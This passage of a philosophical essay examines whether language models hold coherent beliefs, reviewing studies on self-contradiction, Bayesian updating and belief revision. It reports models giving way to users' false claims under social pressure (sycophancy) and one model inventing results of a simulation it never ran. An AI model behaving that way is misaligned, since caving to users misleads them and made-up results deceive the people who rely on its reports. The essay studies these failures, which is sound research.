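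For credences, they rely on an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. We can measure how far credences are from the truth by counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, squaring the distance from each credence, and adding up the squares. The lower this total, called the Brier score, the better. Compare the model's credences of 0.7 and 0.5 with a coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4:

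| | Score if the key is in the drawer | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth wherever the key is. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be. So if a model's function is to be accurate, its credences ought to be coherent, whether or not anyone offers it a bet.

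The claim about fine-tuning is the weak point. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, the people who score a model's answers reward what they *believe* to be true. If the model is really aiming at their approval, the argument for coherence fails as well, because raters disagree. A defender could reply that teachers also mark by what they believe, and their pupils can still aim at the truth. But Hofweber and colleagues infer a model's aims from its training, which is risky, as the comparison with natural selection showed, because a pre-trained model might have an aim that its training didn't directly reward.

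On this account, a model can be subject to the norm of coherence without recognising it. A model that was fine-tuned for truthfulness but did not recognise the norm would be irrational, not arational like a toaster. However, a contradiction in its answers might not be a failure of rationality, because the model is also meant to reproduce contradictory texts. To separate these two explanations, Peter Hase and colleagues trained a new model in 2024 on partly artificial texts whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities followed the amount of incoherence in the texts. Hofweber and colleagues take this as evidence that rational norms are largely effective in models, though we would expect the same result from a model that only copied its data.

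### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

In 2023 Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues reported that ChatGPT gave 15 as the answer to 7 + 8, but answered "false" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They called agreement between a model's answers and its judgments of those answers *generator–validator consistency*. Later studies have used harder material.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme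 correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give such a combination of answers, but the evidence about people makes this hard to accept. Most of the doctoral students Tversky and Kahneman tested had taken advanced courses in statistics and still broke the conjunction rule, and most of the people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment broke a rule they had just endorsed. Besides, a model that gives a bad example of a sonnet has misapplied a concept, which doesn't show that two of its beliefs clash. These results therefore don't show that models are insensitive or unresponsive to a norm of coherence.

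In a second, more direct test, Mancoridis and colleagues asked a model to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. Of two models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself about 2% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini 1.5%.

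The second query was separate, so the model had no record of having written the text it was judging. The test therefore measures at most the second grade of recognition, spotting someone else's breach. The model also had no chance to rewrite the text after judging it, so the test can't show that it fails to act on what it recognises. And a model can agree with itself and still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted its own judgement but failed 39% of the tasks that asked for an example and 52% of those that asked for an edit.

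### The right sum and the wrong button

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to weakness of will. They gave Google's Gemma 2 27B a game with several buttons, each with a different average reward, and told it to collect as much reward as it could in 50 presses. They also told it to write out a well-known algorithm for such games, do the calculation, and act on the result. The algorithm scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often, which favours buttons the player knows little about.

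Over 64 games, the model correctly calculated which button to press 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%).

The model was unresponsive, because its press was not the one its own calculation required. It could write out the rule, so it reached the first grade of recognition, but the rule was a norm about fitting actions to judgements rather than beliefs to one another. Nobody showed the model its calculation and its press together and asked whether they matched, so we don't know whether it could recognise that it had broken the norm.

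The model may have had an ability to act on the calculation that something masked. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button at the start, it played almost as well as the algorithm. But trying every button also gave the model new information, so the result doesn't clearly show a masked ability. They also fine-tuned two smaller Gemma models, rewarding reasoning that earned more in the game, and found that the models explored more and lost less. This improvement resembles the retrained system's, since reward can correct a model's behaviour without the model noticing the incoherence.

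*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) suggests where such mistakes occur by comparing the estimates, conclusions and actions of models playing poker. A player who must pay £10 for a chance at a £30 pot, for example, should do so if her chance of winning is above 10/40, or 25%. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, the action differed from the stated conclusion in only 1.4% of 1,261 decisions. The mistakes came earlier, when the model estimated its chances or moved from the estimates to a conclusion.

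If Gemma's failures were like this, it never drew the conclusion that its figures supported, so it didn't act against its own conclusion about which button to press. Similarly, Davidson's weak-willed agent doesn't go from "better given everything I know" to "better".

Some of what researchers call the "knowing–doing gap" is less interesting here because it doesn't involve ignoring a norm. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the term also covers a model that writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when carrying it out. Having a separate program run the algorithm avoids the problem. The model is like a person who knows how to do long division but drops a digit. However, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that some models moving around a simple grid failed because of how they turned information into action, not because they lacked the information.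 The measurements don't show what caused any particular failure.

### Contradictions in the question

Other studies put a contradiction in the material they give a model. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen models on chains of logical steps, some of which included a premise that contradicted the others. Five models trained to follow instructions, but not to reason at length, never caught the contradiction. They usually followed the chain to the end and answered "true". Larger reasoning models caught it more often but were still far from reliable.

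The five models look like the blind system, but a system is insensitive only if it doesn't register a conflict even when someone points it out. These models may have taken their task to be completing the chain. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) shows how much the task can matter. It tested six recent models on tax cases with conflicting facts. The strongest models calculated the tax as if nothing were wrong and gave the same answer as in the version without the conflict. The same models reported the conflict when asked to check the facts instead.

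This is close to a test for a masked capacity, because the new instruction added no information about the taxpayer. The result suggests that the instruction to solve the case had masked the capacity. The models didn't respond to the contradiction while solving the case, although they could recognise it when asked to look. We can't tell whether they recognised it while calculating and ignored it, or became able to recognise it only once they were checking. Since the contradiction was in facts someone else had supplied, this was again the second grade of recognition.

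de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, looked inside models for signs of recognition. They used 25 pairs of stories. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger. She has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in one version, and in the other she doesn't care what she eats. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the numbers inside each network at the end of the sentence about the cheeseburger. It could tell which version the model was reading about 80% of the time.

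But when the models rated how coherent the stories were, most of them hardly distinguished the two versions. On a seven-point scale, Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories 6.63 on average and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B separated them best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. Two small reasoning models had the same problem, and their reasoning sometimes treated harmless details as incoherent.

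The classifier shows only that the network contains information that differs between the versions, not that the models recognised the contradiction and failed to report it. The classifiers were much less accurate at telling incoherent events from merely unexpected ones, so they may have detected that the cheeseburger was unexpected rather than that it conflicted with Mary's diet. Judging by their ratings, most of these models seem insensitive to the contradictions, but these were contradictions in other people's stories, not between beliefs the models held.

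### Changing an answer without improving it

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested whether five models could find mistakes in their own answers. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and could then change it. On MalAlgoQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, models were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. When they rated film reviews, the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6, so their ability to detect mistakes depends on the task.

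The multiple-choice result is good evidence of the third grade of recognition, because the models picked out faults in their own answers. It is also some evidence of the fourth, because the faults made the models more likely to change their answers. But the faults were wrong answers, not contradictions, so the norm is closer to correspondence than to coherence.

The changes brought almost no improvement. One model had 75.0% of its answers right before reviewing them and 74.1% afterwards. This can happen even when a model detects mistakes fairly well. Suppose it starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and changes 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. It is five times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. But it changes five wrong answers and makes three right ones wrong, so its score improves only if it corrects at least four of the five.

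The study also tested the models with outside guidance about which answers to revise. The model that had started at 75.0% then reached 77.6%, so it repaired only about a tenth of its mistakes. Picking at random from the three remaining options would have repaired a third. These models are therefore closer to a correcting system that is bad at choosing replacements for its mistakes than to the unmoved system, which leaves its answers alone.

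*AbductionBench* (2026) counts a contradiction in a model's reasoning as "unresolved" if the model never acknowledges or resolves it, and as a "backtrack" if the model recognises an error and changes direction. Neither count would include a model that recognises a contradiction but does not act on it, for example by writing "that contradicts what I said earlier" and carrying on. We would need a third count to find out how often models do this.

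### When to treat a patient

We can also check whether a model's decisions fit the probabilities it states. Suppose a doctor thinks that failing to treat a sick patient is four times as bad as treating a healthy one. If the probability of disease is *p*, and treating a healthy patient counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from treating and 4*p* from not treating. Treating is better when 1 − *p* < 4*p*, which means *p* is above 20%. In general, if failing to treat a sick patient is *r* times as bad as treating a healthy one, the threshold is 1/(*r* + 1). A model that accepts the doctor's weighting, puts the probability of disease at 30% and advises against treatment has contradicted itself.

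Researchers seldom know how heavily a model weighs the downsides of each choice, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, looked for patterns that no weighting could explain. They gave each model information about patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and OpenAI's GPT-5 at its highest and lowest reasoning settings, each on four medical tasks.

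A model shouldn't become less willing to diagnose a disease as the probability it gives for that disease goes up. GPT-5 at the high setting passed this test on every task. The others nearly always passed when the choice was between yes and no, though Llama failed half of the comparisons for diabetes. Failures were more common when deferring was an option.

A second, more demanding test looks at all the patients to whom a model gives the same chance of disease, such as 30%. If the model diagnoses those who are ill more often than those who aren't, its decisions must depend on information that the 30% leaves out. Yamin and colleagues found signs of this in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the effect was often small. Knowing whether the patient was ill improved predictions of the model's decision by less than 1% in some cases and by 23% in the worst.

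The decisions contained more information about the patient than the stated probabilities did, whereas in weakness of will someone acts worse than she judges. One explanation is that models report their beliefs imprecisely. The same model's stated probability typically varied by about 0.1 between runs. If a model treats two patients as having a 25% and a 35% chance of disease but reports 30% for both, its decisions could be better for the two patients than its reports suggest, even though its underlying beliefs are coherent.

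Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this by treating a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. Three of the questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions presented four thresholds in three equivalent ways:

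| Act if the probability is above | A miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm | Bet: points won if right, against 1 lost if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

If a model has a single degree of belief about a case, we should be able to infer it from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others. For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder found that the inferred belief put pairs of answers in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, against 50% by chance. For the best models, the single probability they stated was over 90% as useful as a belief inferred from all the other answers.

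OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra also came close to following the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models did not, and they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still have degrees of belief, but not numerical probabilities. Similarly, a person might know that rain is more likely today than tomorrow without being able to give sensible odds for either day.

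Neither study measured any grade of recognition, because nobody showed a model its stated probability next to its decision and asked whether the two fitted. The results are about conformity, which is all that Davidson and Lewis require when they say a believer must be rational for the most part. A computer program that calculates the risk of kidney disease could also conform if someone programmed it to answer all 16 questions from a single figure, but it could not play Werewolf. The capable models' behaviour, by contrast, followed much the same pattern in all three areas, so Smolin and Wilder could fit their method to two areas and still make good predictions about the third.

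It is also unclear whose beliefs a model's answers express. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Two runs of a model may therefore disagree because their reasoning about the case differed, as two doctors' might. Wilder points out that when different prompts bring out different personas, we could interpret the model as one incoherent agent or as several agents with different beliefs. If there are several agents, contradictions between separate conversations, such as those in Yamin and colleagues' experiment and in Mancoridis and colleagues' second test, needn't make any of them incoherent.

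### Is a verdict on a contradiction only more text?

When a model asked about its answers writes "these two answers conflict", a critic can say it has only produced the words that usually follow such a question. Models are often wrong about what influences them. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) deleted words from a text to find those whose deletion changed a model's next prediction, then asked the model whether deleting them would make a difference. On one version of the test, Qwen models wrongly said "no" for 31% to 80% of these words, and Gemma models for 11% to 46%.

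This shows that we shouldn't trust a model's account of why it gave an answer, but its verdict on whether two answers are compatible may still be reliable. People are also bad at knowing which words influenced them, yet they can see that a drawer can't be both full and empty. Judging whether two sentences conflict requires examining the sentences, not the process that produced them.

A better reply to the critic is that a verdict can be text and still affect what the model does. Everything a model writes in a conversation becomes part of what it works from next, much as a note Ana writes to herself can change what she does tomorrow. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* gives some evidence of this. When the researchers inserted reasoning from one decision before a different decision, the model's action tended to follow the inserted reasoning.

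A model's verdict that two of its answers conflict guides revision in the right way only if the verdict depends on whether they really conflict and the revision depends on the verdict. We could test the first condition by giving the model a mix of conflicting and compatible pairs and checking whether it can tell them apart. We could test the second by changing the verdict in the model's own text from "these conflict" to "these are compatible" and seeing whether it still withdraws an answer. If it withdraws an answer only after "these conflict", the verdict has some influence on whether it revises.

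*Solving versus Verifying* comes close to showing that models both notice incoherence and act on it. The researchers added a step in which the same model checked the facts of a tax case for conflicts. With this check, all six models abstained from cases for which they would otherwise have calculated an answer, and they lost little accuracy on cases without conflicts. The verdicts therefore depended on the facts well enough to be useful, and they can guide a model's conduct when someone connects the two. But the researchers added both the check and the response to it, so the result doesn't show that a model would treat a conflict as a reason to stop without that help.

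### Do newer models narrow the gap?

Newer and more capable models are more consistent on several of these measures. In Mancoridis and colleagues' tests, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini contradicted their own judgements far less often than GPT-4o. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the more capable a model was, the better a single belief tended to predict its answers. More reasoning also seems to make the same model more consistent. With its reasoning setting on high rather than low, GPT-5 made decisions that depended less on information missing from its stated probabilities on three of Yamin and colleagues' four medical tasks. On the fourth, diabetes, the study's measures gave conflicting results.

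The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of coherence. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If half of a group of patients smoke, and a model puts the risk of disease at 30% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers, it should put the risk for the whole group at 20%. The language models usually broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical model did. None of them was consistently better than the rest, including GPT-5 at the high setting, which was the most coherent in its decisions.

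A model may also contradict itself less often without being better at noticing or repairing the contradictions that remain. In the tax cases, it was the strongest models that calculated an answer despite the conflicting facts, although they could identify the conflict when asked.

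## Do language models change their answers for good reasons?

A model's answers could fit together perfectly and all be false. To meet norms of correspondence, it has to change its answers when it gets evidence against them and keep them when it doesn't. Users test both every day when they supply new facts or tell a model it is wrong without giving a reason.

### How far evidence should move a credence

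Bayes' rule determines how much a credence should change. For two rival claims, we can write it with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first claim is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose Ana thinks the key must be in the drawer or in her coat, and her odds on the drawer are 1 to 4, a credence of 20%. She shakes the coat and hears nothing. She thinks the chance of silence is 90% if the key is in the drawer and 30% if it is in the coat. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so her odds should triple to 3 to 4, a credence of about 43%, which leaves the coat slightly more likely than the drawer.

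Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. The silence should add log 3 to Ana's log odds wherever they started, so we can compare the change she makes with the change the evidence justifies.

Bayes' rule by itself is a norm of coherence, because it relates Ana's new credences to her old ones. If she wrongly thought that keys in coats never make a sound, she could follow the rule exactly and learn almost nothing from the silence. To follow the evidence well, she also needs roughly correct views about what she would hear in each case.

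### Do models follow Bayes' rule?

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) measures how closely models follow the theorem. In one example, someone names a favourite author. The prior odds come from the probabilities that a model gives to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" after the words "My favourite author is". The posterior odds come from the probabilities of the same two names when the text already includes the remark "I prefer reading social observers". The likelihoods are the probabilities that the model gives to that remark after each author's name.

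According to Bayes' rule, the log odds should change by the log of the likelihood ratio. Imran and colleagues' *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between these expected changes and the model's actual changes, over 6,460 combinations of rival claims, remarks and opening texts. They tested models from five families that had only been pre-trained, the largest with just under 15 billion weights. The coefficient generally rose with size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model.

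A correlation measures whether a model's changes are proportional to the expected changes, not whether they are big enough, so a model that always moved a quarter as far as it should would still score a perfect 1. Every model moved too little. The largest Qwen model's changes in log odds averaged about 48% of the expected size. If Ana updated like this, she would multiply her odds by 3^0.48, or about 1.7, and her credence in the drawer would rise from 20% to 30% instead of 43%.

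These are also next-word probabilities, which may not be credences, and Hofweber and colleagues don't think the models that produce them are subject to norms of coherence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gets closer to a model's view of the facts by applying the coefficient to the model's stated beliefs and to estimates that a probe reads from inside the network.

Newer models can do much better when they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented eight classes of protein and six experiments for telling them apart. They gave each model the prior odds, the probability of every result, and some results, then compared its answer with the exact one. Without reasoning, the models were far off, though the more recent ones often picked the right protein. They were almost exactly right when they reasoned first. In a harder version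 that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of a simulation it hadn't run, but it wrote a working one once it could run code.

These models can clearly apply Bayes' rule, but the protein task gave them all the credences, as an exam question would. Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions, where each model had to judge for itself how well an answer fitted each animal. With reasoning, one Gemma 4 model stayed mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten questions.

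Models seem to have more trouble when nobody tells them how strong the evidence is. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found that models departed widely from Bayes' rule. The models' credences were often worse after they received extra information. When the models bet on a prediction market, many of their bets went against their stated beliefs.

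### Persuading a model that the Earth is flat

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that all our inquiries depend on certain convictions, such as "I have hands", as a door depends on its hinges, so we don't hold them because of evidence and can't easily give them up. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Bergamaschi Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models have similar commitments. They tried to make models accept one falsehood from each of five domains: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was staged, that Spain's capital is Barcelona, that evolution never happened, and that 2 + 2 = 5.

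The models rejected these claims at first. The researchers then chose each move according to the model's last reply. They argued that the model only repeats its training data and knows nothing, or that friendship requires it to trust the user. They used small concessions to extract larger ones, and criticised the model for always conceding a point and then becoming evasive. None of this was evidence about Spain or the shape of the Earth.

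All eight models from 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, gave way, typically within three to eight turns. The falsehood about Barcelona took the least effort and the one about arithmetic took the most. Of eight successors tested in February 2026, GPT-5 mini gave way on all five falsehoods, but GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted appeals to friendship. The study's main text says that every model that had resisted gave way once the researchers attacked its way of arguing. Sokol and colleagues contradict this in the supplement, where they list these three models as resisting in all five domains and say that GPT-5.2 did so over 65 turns.

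The results do not show how often the models gave way. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation up to five times and counted a failure if the model gave way even once, either by endorsing the falsehood or by suspending judgement. A model with an independent 10% chance of giving way in each run would fail this test 41% of the time over five runs (1 − 0.9⁵). In a later revision, they say their results show only that such failures occur.

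They also instructed GPT-5.2 to be friendly and then pressed it about the Moon landing. After long philosophical argument and personal attacks, it said that it had no justified credence in the landing, and that if it had to give a number to represent suspending judgement, the number would be 50%. Sokol and colleagues conclude that its usual resistance is a rhetorical tool and not the sign of a stable worldview. But this was one model and one topic, and the model never said that the landing was fake. It had accepted an argument for general scepticism, as philosophy students sometimes do in a seminar before going to catch a bus whose timetable they trust completely. (It may also matter whether the model gave way or only the friendly character it was playing.)

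Even if no model has core beliefs, models could still have ordinary ones. Sokol and colleagues credit a model with a belief, in a deflationary sense, if it consistently asserts something, justifies it and draws the right conclusions from it. They ask whether any of these beliefs are more central than others.

### Evidence, politeness or no opinion

A model that switches to the user's answer may be doing any of these things:

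- *Treating the user's word as evidence.* Its estimate of the facts has changed.
- *Accommodating the user.* Its estimate is the same as before, but it says what the user wants to hear.
- *Improvising.* It has no stable estimate, and gives whatever answer the conversation so far makes likely.

Of the three explanations, only improvising counts directly against having beliefs. A guest who politely agrees that the soup is delicious, for example, still has her own opinion of it. The explanations predict different results in at least three tests.

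| Test | Evidence | Accommodation | Improvising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the source of the claim more reliable | Gives way more often | Little difference | No consistent difference |
| Hide the answer from the user | Little difference | Gives way less often | No consistent difference |
| Ask other questions that depend on the same fact | Answers change to match | Answers stay as they were | Answers don't fit together |

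Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran the first two tests on four recent models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). "Sycophancy" is the usual name for excessive agreement with users. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer. Models switched to the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than when it was only the user's belief. They also followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the more trustworthy source.

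To test for accommodation, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's mistake misled the models about as often in both cases, although they had understood who would see the answer.

These results support the view that models treat the user's word as evidence. They also fit Flores's idea of a capacity to respond to evidence, because stronger evidence had more effect. Gottlieb and colleagues would deny that anything said in a conversation is a model's reason, but they don't base this on how models behave.

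Accommodation could still play a part. People who have learnt to agree with others may do so out of habit, even when they aren't listening, and training could give a model the same habit. Models also followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when the user made it than when a neutral third party did. *BASIL* (2025) proposes measuring this difference by comparing a model's credence when nobody has given an opinion, when a third party has, and when the user has. If the credence moves more for the user than for the third party, the extra movement might be accommodation, unless the model has reason to think the user is better informed.

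### Is there a stable estimate underneath?

The third test in the table would show whether a model's underlying estimate changes when its answer does. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) comes close to this test by measuring several signs of confidence in the same conversation. The study separates what a user does, such as asking again or saying the model is wrong, from any answer the user supplies.

On short factual questions, whether models' answers became more or less accurate depended almost entirely on the answer supplied to them. Tran tested 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice. Asking repeatedly corrected two of the answers, starting a new chat corrected none, and supplying the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. But supplying a plausible wrong answer also led models to abandon many correct ones. Saying only "I think that's wrong" made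 answers unstable without making them more accurate. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models usually copied a supplied correct answer word for word, so they may have been repeating text rather than weighing it. Repetition can't fully explain Shapira and colleagues' results, because their models responded to a source's reliability even when the wording of the claim stayed the same.

Tran compared four measures: the confidence the model stated, the probability of the words in its answer, a reading taken from inside the network, and the probability the model gave, when asked, that its answer was true. These often changed in different ways after the same message, and Tran concludes that they can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence. But the model may still have one underlying confidence that one of the measures estimates well and the others estimate badly.

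The probability the model assigns to an answer being true may be the good measure, since it distinguished right answers from wrong ones well both before and after the user's message. When Qwen2.5-7B gave up a correct answer for the user's wrong one, the probability it assigned to the answer it gave being true fell by 0.85 on average. This looks like accommodation, because the model mostly indicated that the user's answer was false when asked whether it was true. But this result comes from one small, older model, and Shapira and colleagues' models may behave differently.

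Other findings suggest that models' estimates are fragile. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues) reports that a model can give the same correct answer every time it is asked and still abandon it after mild interference. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, 2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, but gave too much weight to advice against it. A Bayesian would change an answer's log odds by equal amounts in response to equally reliable advice for and against it.

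Coherence also depends on whether a model can see its earlier answers. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate chats, almost every model broke the rules of probability in more than half of the cases. In a single chat, where a model can keep to what it has already said, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one case out of 30. The difference could mean that a model has no estimate until it states one, or only that it estimates with some error and then tries to be consistent.

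On the other side, Smolin and Wilder showed that a single inferred degree of belief predicts many of a capable model's answers, which would be surprising if the model were improvising. But they didn't test the models under pressure from a user. A researcher could run the third test properly by inferring a model's degree of belief from many decisions before a user challenges it, and again from further decisions after the model gives way, but none of these studies does this. If the model now says that Barcelona is the capital of Spain but would still send a letter for the Spanish government to Madrid, it was accommodating the user.

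### Is steadfastness a fair test?

Believers should sometimes change their minds, so counting how often a model changes its answer can't show whether it responds well to evidence. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) criticises earlier tests for counting every change as capitulation, and treats yielding and resisting as products of a single process of updating. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) points out that following a user who happens to be right may be proper updating. But as Shapira and colleagues argue, whether a change was justified depends on the support the model had at the time. Checking whether the new answer is true isn't enough, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can be true.

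The question "Are you sure?" can be evidence that an answer is wrong because, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) notes, a user who agreed with the answer would be unlikely to ask. Suppose users ask it after 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The question should then divide the odds that the answer is right by four. A model that was 90% confident should drop to about 69% and keep its answer. A model that was 75% confident should drop to about 43% and, if there is only one alternative, switch. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question alone made models change between 4% and 11% of their answers, which could be reasonable if those were the answers they were least sure of. When users explicitly asserted something false, models changed 15% to 34% of their answers.

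*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, from the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, turns this idea into a test. A model is *belief-consistent* if, on average, it defers no more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. A model that gives up 1% of its high-confidence answers and 5% of its low-confidence ones passes, as does a model that gives up 20% and 60%. A model that gives up 20% and 10% fails, even though it defers less often than the second model.

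There is some evidence that language models change their answers in the pattern we would expect if they had good reasons. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, tried to talk six models out of their answers over several rounds. Models were more likely to change their answers if they had started with lower confidence. When an answer changed, the model's stated confidence had usually been falling for several rounds, from an average of 4.2 out of 5. A test that recorded only the final switch would miss this decline. But Huang and colleagues suggest that stated confidence may be only weakly connected to anything stable inside the model.

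A fair test also has to include good evidence, or a model could pass by never changing its answer. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions. A model should answer the same way whether or not someone asserts their authority, and differently when the evidence supports a different answer. The first condition seems too strict, because a doctor's word about a rash is evidence even if she gives no argument.

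Shapira and colleagues show why both kinds of test are necessary. When half of the user's suggested answers were right and half were wrong, Opus 5 adopted them 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the source was trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet, increases of only 6 percentage points for Opus and 20 for Sonnet. Opus would look like the better reasoner on the first test alone. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less likely to follow good sources. In two smaller models, removing a few weights that supported deference also weakened useful updating. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) gives a similar warning about efforts to make models less agreeable.

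People give way under pressure too. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants followed the group on about a third of these trials, but about three quarters did so at least once. By the standard that Sokol and colleagues applied to models, most of these people failed to hold on to what they could see. They conformed much less when they could write their answers privately, which suggests that many had just been going along with the group. Sokol and colleagues didn't test people in the conversations they used with models, so their claim that humans would have held firm rests on theories of human belief, not on a comparison.

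Sokol and colleagues want some commitments to resist almost anything, which also conflicts with Helton and Flores's capacity view that a state no evidence could change isn't a belief. We can reconcile the two by requiring a model to ignore general scepticism and appeals to friendship but respond to evidence about the particular claim. Evidence that 2 + 2 = 5 is hard to imagine, but if several reliable newspapers reported that the Spanish parliament had moved the capital to Barcelona, a model that still answered Madrid would be making a mistake.

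## What could be attributed to such a system instead of ordinary belief?

After all these tests, a system may still say one thing, judge another, and never reconcile them. Besides saying that it believes both answers or that it believes nothing, an interpreter could say that it has several separate sets of beliefs, that it is partway to believing each answer, or that it has states that explain its behaviour as beliefs would but may not be beliefs.

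### Several sets of beliefs

Lewis believed that the street ran east–west, that the railway ran north–south, and that the two were parallel. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so if he had believed whatever followed from these three beliefs, he would have believed everything. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), he explained that he didn't because his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments. One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, another contained the belief about the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and each guided him in different situations. Once he put them together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

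Andy Egan argued in "Seeing and Believing" (2008) that fragmentation can be an advantage, even for a mind with unlimited processing power. Perception may give us beliefs automatically, before we have checked them. In a fully unified mind, a mistaken belief of this kind would affect everything else at once. A fragmented mind can keep such a belief separate for a while and compare it with its existing beliefs.

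Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo proposed in 2021 that we describe a mind by listing what information is available to it *for which purpose*. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but agree at once that "dreamt" is one. They have the information for checking the word but not for finding it. We can describe the unmoved system in the same way:

| Purpose | Information available |
|---|---|
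| Saying where the key is | The key is in the drawer |
| Saying what is in the drawer | The drawer is empty |
| Judging whether its answers fit | It has given both answers, and they can't both be true |

Every row is consistent, including the last, so the system can recognise the clash without any of its fragments containing a contradiction. The same description fits GPT-4o when it wrote lines that broke a rhyme scheme and then correctly said so, because one fragment guided the writing and another guided the judging.

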